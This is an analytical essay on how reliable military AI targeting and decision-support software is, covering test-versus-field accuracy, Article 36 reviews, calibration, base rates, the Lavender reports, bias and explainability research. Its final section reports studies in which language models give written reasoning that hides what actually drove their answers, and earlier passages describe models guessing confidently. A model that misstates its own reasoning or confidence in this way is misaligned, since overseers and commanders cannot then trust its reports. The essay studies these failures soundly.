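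The enemy also changes tactics. Since 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine have covered some tanks with sheet-metal shells to protect them from drones, which makes the tanks look like sheds. A classifier that relies on the outline of a turret may not recognise them, although an analyst who has read about the shells will. A change is harder to detect when fighters start to use the same white vans as local bakers. The images still look exactly like the test images, so staff get no warning that the correct classification has changed.

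Deliberate deception is worse still, because test statistics are based on the assumption that difficult cases turn up by chance. An enemy who discovers a reliable way to fool the software will use it repeatedly. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a detection system on US Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. The system detected none of them, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

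Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, expects AI to do better in the air or on the open ocean than in a ruined street, where civilians move unpredictably and fighters hide among them. Ramos, who led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, is arguing against autonomous weapons and offers no measurements. His own story also shows that people make mistakes in such places. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, but his platoon fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped. The test that matters for decision support is therefore whether analysts make fewer errors in such places with the software than without it, which testing the software alone cannot show.

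The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. An ordinary test measures reliability, but to measure robustness testers have to seek out varied conditions, such as snow, decoys and unfamiliar tractors.

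### Accuracy in the test and in the field

Few published figures compare how the same military software performs in different conditions. In 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that had performed well when looking for a single missile from an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson.

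The best-known figures for Maven date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These figures are not a reliable guide to Maven today, because image recognition has improved a great deal and the platform now contains different software. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drop in snow has shrunk along with the overall error rate.

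Civilian research suggests that classifiers normally lose some accuracy on new data, even without an enemy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for a standard collection of photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. The classifiers they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Those that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too, so test scores may help a buyer choose between products, but they don't give a commander the actual error rate.

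These cases are too few and too different for a staff to work out from them how much to lower test results in general. They do show that the drop can be large enough to change a decision, and that a change as ordinary as a different camera angle can cause it.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some states had proposed an international body to conduct these reviews, but the proposal got little support. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that scholars disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same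 duty on states outside the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review, but the need is less clear for decision-support software, which does not fire anything. The ICRC considers that Article 36 covers such software where it affects how weapons are used. On a narrower reading, a "means of warfare" is equipment that inflicts harm or directly delivers it, and a "method" is a way of fighting, such as a siege. Software that draws a box around a vehicle would then be neither, and would be treated like maps, binoculars and radios, which also influence attacks but do not undergo weapons reviews.

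A practical argument for the narrower reading is that armies have few lawyers qualified to do these reviews, and almost any military software affects the use of weapons somehow. If a program that schedules fuel deliveries needs a full review, the lawyers will have less time to review a program that proposes targets.

Vestner and Borgesano draw on cyber operations, where tools capable of causing harm and destruction undergo review. By that measure, a classifier that only labels images would probably not need review. But they add that a review should cover distinction, proportionality and precautions when AI makes those assessments itself. They also think that a seller state's review does not release the buyer from doing its own, and that a state should review software originally made for civilian purposes when acquiring it for use in conflict. This matters for a platform like Maven, which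 has included a commercial language model.

Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), warn against spending too much effort on the wording of Article 36. They favour a functional approach, which they credit to the lawyer Damian Copeland. Under this approach, reviewers ask what the software does, whether international law regulates that function, and whether the armed forces can comply with the law when using the software. For example, the law regulates estimating civilian harm but mostly does not regulate scheduling fuel deliveries.

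The functional approach seems better. A classifier's errors in telling tanks from tractors matter whether its output goes to an analyst or to a munition, so it would be odd to examine them only when the software guides a weapon. The approach also addresses the worry about overworked lawyers, who can leave out software whose output does not normally inform a decision about a target, a weapon or the expected civilian harm. But it is easier to defend as good practice than as the settled meaning of the treaty, and a state that prefers the narrow reading can still say it complies with Article 36.

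A reviewer will rarely find that every use of decision-support software is unlawful. A classifier with a 5 per cent false positive rate may be acceptable for telling analysts where to look, but it would be a very poor basis for attacking every vehicle it flags. The review is therefore most useful for setting conditions on use, because it covers whether use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". According to Goussac and Liivoja, a finding that the normal or expected use is unlawful should override any advice in favour of the system. If the use is lawful, perhaps under conditions, decision-makers can then weigh technical, operational and ethical advice.

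Reviewers need to foresee the effects of a system in its expected use, and Goussac and Liivoja argue that this can be difficult or even impossible when nobody can explain how the software gets from input to output. This overstates the problem for conditions covered by testing, where testers can measure the error rate without such an explanation. The argument is more convincing for untested conditions. A reviewer who knows that a classifier relies on heat can predict trouble at dawn, but without knowing what it relies on, they have no basis for extending the results of summer tests to any other season.

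Companies also hold much of the evidence. The developer may have far more performance data than the army, and contracts or trade secrets can keep that data from the reviewer. A state can make access to test data a condition of the contract when it buys the software, but it has much less leverage once its forces depend on the product.

### What the reviewer should pass on

Article 36 does not require reviewers to give the commander anything, but the duty to verify means the commander has to judge how reliable the software is. A certificate marked "approved" is not enough for that. For the village classifier, a useful statement from the reviewers could fit on one page.

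| What the commander needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and task | The version from March; flags tanks in daylight drone video |
| Tested conditions | Open farmland, May to September, clear weather, camera looking down at an angle |
| Result | 50 of 1,000 civilian vehicles flagged as tanks: 5 per cent, with a range of 3.8 to 6.5 per cent; missed tanks reported separately |
| Known failures | Drilling rigs, harvesters with long booms, vehicles under camouflage nets |
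| Untested conditions | Snow, cities, night, decoys |
| Limits of use | A flag tells analysts where to look and is never the sole basis for an attack |

The list of untested conditions may be the most important entry in the statement, and the one a developer has least reason to write. If the unit moves to a city in winter and the list includes those conditions, the staff can see that they no longer have a measured error rate. The commander then has to treat the software like an informant with no track record.

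The staff can then build a small record of their own. If they confirm by other means that 60 local vehicles are civilian, and the software flags none of them, the rate at which it wrongly flags civilian vehicles in those conditions is probably below 5 per cent. This is weak evidence by laboratory standards, but it comes from the area where the software will be used. The result will go out of date when the season or the enemy's behaviour changes, and a software update may require a new test and review.

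### American and British rules

The main US rules on testing autonomy in weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. This requirement is directly relevant to the problem of distribution shift. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

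The directive applies to weapon systems, which leaves a large gap for decision support. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator, so it can cover targeting software that forms part of a weapon. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that runs at a headquarters when the weapon is an ordinary bomb. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want the directive to cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile itself. But their proposed definition requires the software to be capable of engaging targets without further human intervention, so it might not cover Maven when it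 is used as decision support and a person approves each strike.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, after the deadline had passed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. It is unclear whether officials have finished it since. The same article reports that the United States and Russia had safeguards removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons. The cuts included the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected.

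The White House memorandum also requires testing and evaluation of AI other than weapons across the national security agencies. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. It also bars companies from materially changing a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This last rule may be the most useful to a commander, since a test result means little if the supplier can replace the software after the test.

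In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. If AI starts to initiate actions, the Pentagon's earlier tests of software as an aid to analysts will not show how well it performs in that role.

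A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 sets out faster approval, but only for systems that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Officials must also accept test results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. Reusing results saves time and is often sensible, but conditions can differ even when the threat is the same. For example, the same drone can look and sound different over a desert base and a port. The lighter treatment of sensors follows the narrow view of what needs a review, although a sensor's error can lead to an attack.

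KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Four told the auditors that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding instructions. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026.

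Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Identifying risks is also part of a good project team's job. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because an army relies on monitoring after deployment to find out when conditions no longer match those in the test.

Article 36 binds the United Kingdom, where military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence carry out the reviews. The ministry published its main policy on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. The policy covers AI across defence, including decision support, which avoids the American difficulty of deciding whether a program at a headquarters is part of a weapon. It requires testing and evaluation throughout a system's life, and each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. But the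 policy does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials, so a British commander, like an American one, still needs to see the test results.

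## What a confidence score tells the commander

A test record describes how software performed over many cases, but the commander has to decide about one. When the village classifier flags a vehicle, the screen usually shows a label with a confidence score, such as "Tank, 84%". The score is meant to indicate how likely the label is to be correct, but staff can treat it as a probability only if someone has compared earlier scores with what the vehicles turned out to be.

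### How software produces a score

An image classifier typically ends by computing a raw number for each label on its list. Suppose it computes 4 for "tank", 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "lorry". A formula called softmax turns these into percentages. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each raw number, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. It then divides each result by their total, 64.7, so "tank" scores 84 per cent, "tractor" 11 per cent and "lorry" 4 per cent.

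The percentages add up to 100 whatever is in the picture. If the object is a drilling rig and the list has no label for rigs, the formula still divides 100 per cent among tank, tractor and lorry. A high score therefore means that the image matched one label much better than the others, but it may not have matched any of them well.

Small changes in the raw numbers also have large effects on the score. If the number for "tank" rises from 4 to 6, the score rises from 84 to 98 per cent. Training tends to push the numbers up in this way because it keeps adjusting the parameters to raise the score of each right answer, even after the classifier gets nearly all its training images right. Many classifiers' scores are therefore higher than their accuracy on new images.

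### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and how often outputs with those scores are correct. If the village classifier is well calibrated, about 84 of every 100 vehicles it labels "tank" with a score of 84 per cent really are tanks.

To measure this, testers run the software on images whose correct labels they know, group the outputs by score and count the correct ones in each group. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is common.

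| Score | Outputs | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70% | 200 | 60% | 110 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70 to 90% | 300 | 80% | 210 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90 to 100% | 500 | 96% | 420 (84%) | 12 points |

The average gap, weighted by group size, is 10 points. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error. If an officer accepts only flags that this software scores above 90 per cent, 84 per cent of them are correct.

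Engineers can often repair such a gap by dividing all the raw numbers by a constant before applying the formula. Dividing by two lowers the first vehicle's score from 84 to 63 per cent and leaves "tank" as the top label. Engineers choose the constant that makes the scores fit the test images, so the repair holds only for conditions like those in the test.

Good calibration alone does not make software useful. If one object in a hundred is a target, a program that scores every object at 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not help the staff find the targets.

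### Why scores stay high when conditions change

In effect, training draws borders between the labels, and a confidence score rises with an image's distance from the nearest border. The score does not measure how unfamiliar the image is. It sometimes falls for unfamiliar images, for example when fog blurs the view and no label fits much better than another. But a harvester with a long boom and a hot engine may resemble nothing in the training data and still score highly as a "tank", because it lies far from the border on that side.

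Scores can also become wrong when the proportion of tanks changes, even if the images look exactly as they did in the test. Suppose half the test images showed tanks and the scores were well calibrated, so that for every civilian vehicle that scored 90 per cent, nine tanks did too. The unit now watches a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. There are 99 civilian vehicles for each tank instead of one, so for every nine tanks that score 90 per cent, 99 civilian vehicles do too. Only about 8 per cent of the vehicles shown on the screen with a score of 90 per cent are tanks.

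### Ten thousand examined, 585 flagged

The base rate is the share of lawful targets among everything a system examines. Staff who ignore it will badly misjudge how likely a flagged person or object is to be a lawful target. Suppose a system examines 10,000 people or objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets, and its false positive rate is 5 per cent, the same as in the village classifier's test.

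| | Lawful targets | Not lawful targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system flags 585 people or objects, of which 90 (about 15 per cent) are targets. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-targets that the system flags, is 5 per cent (495 of 9,900). The false discovery rate, which is the share of flags that are wrong, is 85 per cent (495 of 585). A developer will naturally quote the false positive rate, but a commander looking at a flag needs the false discovery rate to judge how likely the flag is to be wrong.

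The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were lawful targets, the same software would produce 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so two thirds of its flags would be right. If 5,000 were lawful targets, about 95 per cent would be right. Software that did well against an armoured column may therefore do very badly in a town, where a smaller share of vehicles are lawful targets, even if it recognises each vehicle just as accurately.

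With 100 targets in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten flags to be correct. The village classifier's measured rate is uncertain, with a range of 3.8 to 6.5 per cent, so between 12 and 19 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The system could still save analysts a great deal of work, because it reduces 10,000 cases to 585 and misses only ten targets. A flagged object is about fifteen times as likely to be a target as one picked at random, which is a good reason to examine it more closely but a very poor reason to attack it.

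Lawyers and engineers do not always use the same words for these rates. Wolf's definition of the "rate of false positives" fits the false positive rate, but his examples give false discovery rates, such as two wrong out of ten people classified as targets. A false discovery rate of 1 per cent means one mistake in a hundred flags, whereas a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean 99 mistakes alongside 90 correct flags in the example above.

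### Indirect signs and compounding errors

An army may attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, not because of what they wear. Wolf therefore treats a uniform as a "proxy feature", an indirect sign that usually accompanies the legally relevant fact. When the states at war require their soldiers, and only their soldiers, to wear uniforms, the sign is so reliable that the remaining doubt hardly matters. Where fighters dress like everyone else, no single sign is nearly as reliable.

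Suppose software reports with 95 per cent confidence that a person in a drone image is wearing an enemy uniform, and the score is well calibrated. The score applies only to the clothing. Before an attack, the staff also have to conclude that the uniform is not surplus from a market, that the wearer belongs to the enemy's forces, that he is not a medic, wounded or trying to surrender, and that the person now in the sights is the one in the image. The software has established none of this, and some of it may depend on things no camera can record.

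With the clothing itself, that makes five conclusions. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one such chain in four contains a mistake.

Errors are rarely fully independent. If they always fell on the same cases, the whole chain would be right 95 per cent of the time, and if they never overlapped, 75 per cent. Overlap therefore helps when every step has to be right, but it does harm when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. This happened in the review of the Belgrade embassy target, where the reviewers' databases shared the same fault.

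### Combining signs and setting a threshold

Weak signs can be stronger evidence in combination. Wolf imagines ten such signs. A person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the target group. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing. Some signs count against membership, and just one of these could reduce the probability almost to zero.

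Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software flags a person. In another of Wolf's examples, anyone who shows the full set of signs is 99 per cent certain to be a target, but only half of the real targets show the full set. A commander who requires all the signs will wrongly flag very few people but miss the other half of the targets. Accepting 90 per cent of the signs would find more targets but also flag more civilians.

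Lowering a threshold adds flags that are less accurate than the average for the whole list. Suppose Wolf's strict setting and the looser one in the table above belong to the same software. The strict setting finds 50 of the 100 targets, with about one wrong flag in a hundred. The looser setting finds 90, with 495 wrong flags. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 40 targets and about 494 people or objects that are not targets. Only about 7 per cent of the added flags are right, compared with 15 per cent for the whole list.

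Wolf expects the commander to weigh missed targets against wrongly flagged civilians, as with any other precaution whose feasibility is in question. To do so, the commander needs to know how many of each error to expect at each possible threshold. Moving the threshold changes how many civilians the army will mistake for fighters, so adjusting it should not be left to an operator as a technical detail.

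### The Lavender reports

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the most detailed public account of a system that scores people. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They said the Lavender software used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. One officer said that, at its peak, the software marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

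Lavender's training data came from known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of the signs it might use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Civilians can do both for ordinary reasons, especially in a war. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had the same name as a militant.

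About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found 90 per cent of the markings accurate, and the army then let officers use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence, the sources said. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each. This check removes women marked by mistake, but it does not catch the error he considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

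Because the staff sampled people whom the software had already marked, the remaining 10 per cent is a false discovery rate. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would be wrongly marked. Among the roughly 2.3 million people in Gaza, that is a false positive rate of less than 0.2 per cent, so the same software could be described as "wrong about one person in 600" or "wrong about one target in ten". If the sample contained 300 people, the true false discovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent.

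There is stronger reason to doubt that the 10 per cent error rate held throughout the war. One officer said that on days without enough targets, staff lowered the threshold for attack, and that Lavender then marked more police and civil defence workers. As the threshold example shows, the added names would have been more likely to be wrong than those in the sample.

The staff had also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking a sample use the same loose definition as those who chose the training data, they will count a wrongly marked civil defence worker as a correct result.

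Later steps could add errors. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person seemed to have entered the family home, which the air force might then bomb. Finding someone through a phone works only if the owner has the phone with them and its reported location is accurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) considers neither assumption safe enough for a strike, because people in a war may change their numbers or devices, and the usual ways of locating a phone are too imprecise on their own.

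The Israeli army rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed targets. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

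Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Meyer (2024) notes in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that *Fortune* could not verify what the unnamed officers said, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify it without access to the army's systems. The Israeli news site Ynetnews also published the 90 per cent figure, but this is not independent confirmation, because Ynetnews took the figure from the *Guardian*, and +972 had given the *Guardian* its sources' accounts.

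The evidence is stronger on some points than on others. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds suspects by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the decisions. His lecture fits poorly with the army's blanket denial and makes it likely that such a system existed. The claim that officers spent only seconds on each name depends on the unnamed sources. The army's reference to its directives does not refute those sources, because directives describe what analysts are supposed to do.

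Human Rights Watch believes that the tool in the lecture was Lavender or shared its technology, and that it used "positive unlabelled learning". Engineers using this method train software on a list of known members and a much larger population whose status is unknown. The software can then estimate how likely a person is to be on the list, which differs from the chance that the person is a member. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of being on the list. If the list is a representative sample of a quarter of all members, that person's chance of being a member is 80 per cent, but if it contains half of all members, the chance is 40 per cent. Nobody knows how many members are missing from the list, so the confidence score depends partly on an assumption about the people the army is trying to identify.

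### Bias in scores

A list of known militants is unlikely to be a fair sample. It contains the people an intelligence service managed to identify, perhaps because they used phones carelessly or lived in a district under close surveillance. Software trained on the list will then give higher scores to others who share those traits. Human Rights Watch adds that broad official definitions of terrorism could also enter the training data.

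In one of Wolf's examples, nearly all the targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and nearly all the civilians to another. Software trained on this data may learn to treat signs of ethnicity, such as dress, as signs that someone is a target. If an army then uses the software where civilians belong to the first group, it will flag many of them by mistake. A test on data with the same imbalance would not have revealed the problem.

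Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, also point to a technical cause. Classifiers tend to recognise a category less well if it is rare in the training data. Bias can also reinforce itself in use. If software repeatedly flags men from one neighbourhood, living there can come to count as evidence against them. Bode and Bhila argue that such bias can be unlawful even if unintended, because the law of armed conflict forbids adverse distinction on grounds such as race, religion or sex.

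A confidence score can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose the software flags 100 people as fighters, each with a score of 90 per cent, and 90 of them are fighters. Of the 100, 80 live in a town, where 76 of the flags are correct, and 20 live in a farming district, where only 14 are. The commander in the farming district still sees a score of 90 per cent, although only 70 per cent of these flags are correct there. Testers can find such differences only if they count each group separately and have enough cases from each.

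### Language models and guessing

Language models often give an answer without a confidence score. The model computes a probability for each word or word fragment, but this measures how likely the text is to continue that way, not how likely the statement is to be true. "The convoy crossed the bridge at dawn" and "at first light the vehicles went over the bridge" make the same claim, but their words have different probabilities. The reader can't judge truth by fluency either, because a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

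If a user asks how confident the model is, the model may output "90 per cent", but this number is also generated text, and testers would have to check its calibration as they would for any other score. Asking the same question ten times and comparing the answers shows how consistent the model is, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

Some models guess far more readily than others when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) blames grading that rewards right answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the test deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and deducts none for declining to answer. Under that rule, a guess raises the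 score on average only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. To raise that threshold to 80 per cent, the test would have to deduct four times as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one.

The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly rather than declined, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor. According to The Decoder, the rates for leading models in November 2025 included 64 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 and 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at its high setting.

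The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much it knows as well as on its hallucination rate. In the same set of results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. For every 100 questions, it got 53 right, got about 41 wrong and declined six, so about 44 per cent of its answers were wrong. A model with the same rate that answered 90 questions correctly would be wrong in only about 9 per cent of its answers. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1 per cent, belongs to the small model MiniCPM5-1B, which declines almost every question that it cannot answer correctly.

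The test covers general subjects such as business, law and health, so its results do not predict how often a model will invent something about an enemy brigade. But they give a commander's staff reason to ask which model and setting their platform uses, and whether anyone has tested it on questions that the available intelligence cannot answer. An upgrade can nearly halve how often a model guesses, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, while the answers on the screen look much the same.

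A language model can also omit a confidence score when it summarises another system's output. If a classifier reports "possible tank, 62 per cent" and the model's summary mentions "a tank at the edge of the village", the commander cannot tell from the summary that the identification was uncertain.

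## Whether the system can give its reasons, and whether the law requires them

Suppose the village classifier labels a drilling rig with its boom lowered as a "tank", with a score of 84 per cent. Even if the score is well calibrated, the analyst cannot tell from it that this label is one of the wrong ones. To see that, the analyst needs to know what in the image produced the label. Engineers have several methods of finding this out, but all of them can mislead.

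### Ways to explain one flag

The most direct method is to use software that people can read. Engineers could write a scorecard that gives a vehicle three points for a long tube, two for tracks and one for being over six metres long, and flags any vehicle with at least five. The rig gets six points, half of them for the tube, so the analyst looks at the tube again and recognises a boom. The points are certain to be the real reason for the flag, because the software flags vehicles by adding them up. But the scorecard cannot process images, so it relies on another program to detect the tube, usually an image classifier that nobody can read. If the classifier labels a shadow as a tube, the vehicle still gets three points.

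The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In her view, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are meaningful entries in a table, such as a vehicle's speed. Readable models are much harder to build for raw pixels.

For an existing image classifier, engineers can map which parts of the picture influenced the score. One technique is to cover a small patch in grey, run the classifier again, record how far the score falls and move on to the next patch. The score of 84 per cent came from a raw number of 4 for "tank". Suppose that covering the tracks lowers this number to 3.5 and the score to 77 per cent, while the numbers for the other labels stay the same. Covering the tube lowers the number to 1 and the score to 21 per cent. The display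 then colours the tube bright red to show the analyst where to look. If the red patch were on the field behind the vehicle, the analyst would have found a worse fault, because the label would depend on the surroundings.

Such a map shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier but not what it responded to there, which could be the tube's shape, its heat or its shadow. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites Rudin's example of a photograph of a dog, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked very much like the map for "transverse flute".

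Some mapping methods have failed a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained classifiers with random numbers, so the classifiers could no longer recognise anything, yet some of the maps hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture, which an analyst could easily mistake for the classifier's reasons.

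An analyst can also look at the training images that most resemble the flagged one. Before a classifier picks a label, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, and a program can search for, say, the three training images with the closest lists. If one of them is a harvester mislabelled as a tank, the analyst has found a fault that may affect many other flags. If all three show tanks on a summer parade and the flagged vehicle is in snow, the analyst has reason to doubt that the training covered such cases. But the search always returns three images, even if none is similar, so the display should also show how close they are. The analyst may also mistake a blurred rig for a tank after seeing it beside three clear photographs of tanks.

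A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer. A program might find that the label would have been "tractor" if the tube had been a third shorter. The analyst can then ask whether anyone can judge the tube's length from this angle. If moving the vehicle off the road would also change the label, the label depends on the vehicle's location, which does not make it a tank. Usually many changes would alter the label, but the program shows only one or two. The smallest may be a scatter of altered pixels too faint for anyone to see, which shows that the label is fragile but gives the analyst nothing to check against the real vehicle.

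A language model can generate written reasons for labelling a vehicle a "tank", such as that it has a gun, that it moved at night with two others and that report 14 places an armoured unit nearby. An analyst who opens report 14 and finds that it concerns another village has caught an error that no map of the image would have revealed. But these reasons, like a model's stated confidence, are generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the label. If the label came from a separate classifier, the language model may have no information about how that classifier works.

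### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The results of an early experiment were encouraging. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of the images had influenced the classifier, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a likely influence rose from 12 to 25. However, the fault was obvious, and these students already knew how classifiers fail.

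In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues found much less benefit. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The maps were meant to help clinicians notice a bad model, but when the researchers used a deliberately biased one, its predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

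Written explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when it was no more accurate.

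Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a plausible account of these mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. A red patch on a vehicle's tube makes the answer easier to check because it directs the analyst to something they can judge by eye. A long paragraph about the vehicle mostly gives them more to read, unless it cites reports they can open.

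None of these experiments involved military analysts, and most participants had little at stake. An army could run its own test by mixing known errors into a practice set, giving explanations to half the analysts and counting how many errors each half catches. It should also count the correct flags that analysts reject, since analysts would also catch many errors if the explanations made them doubt everything.

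### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for choosing "A".

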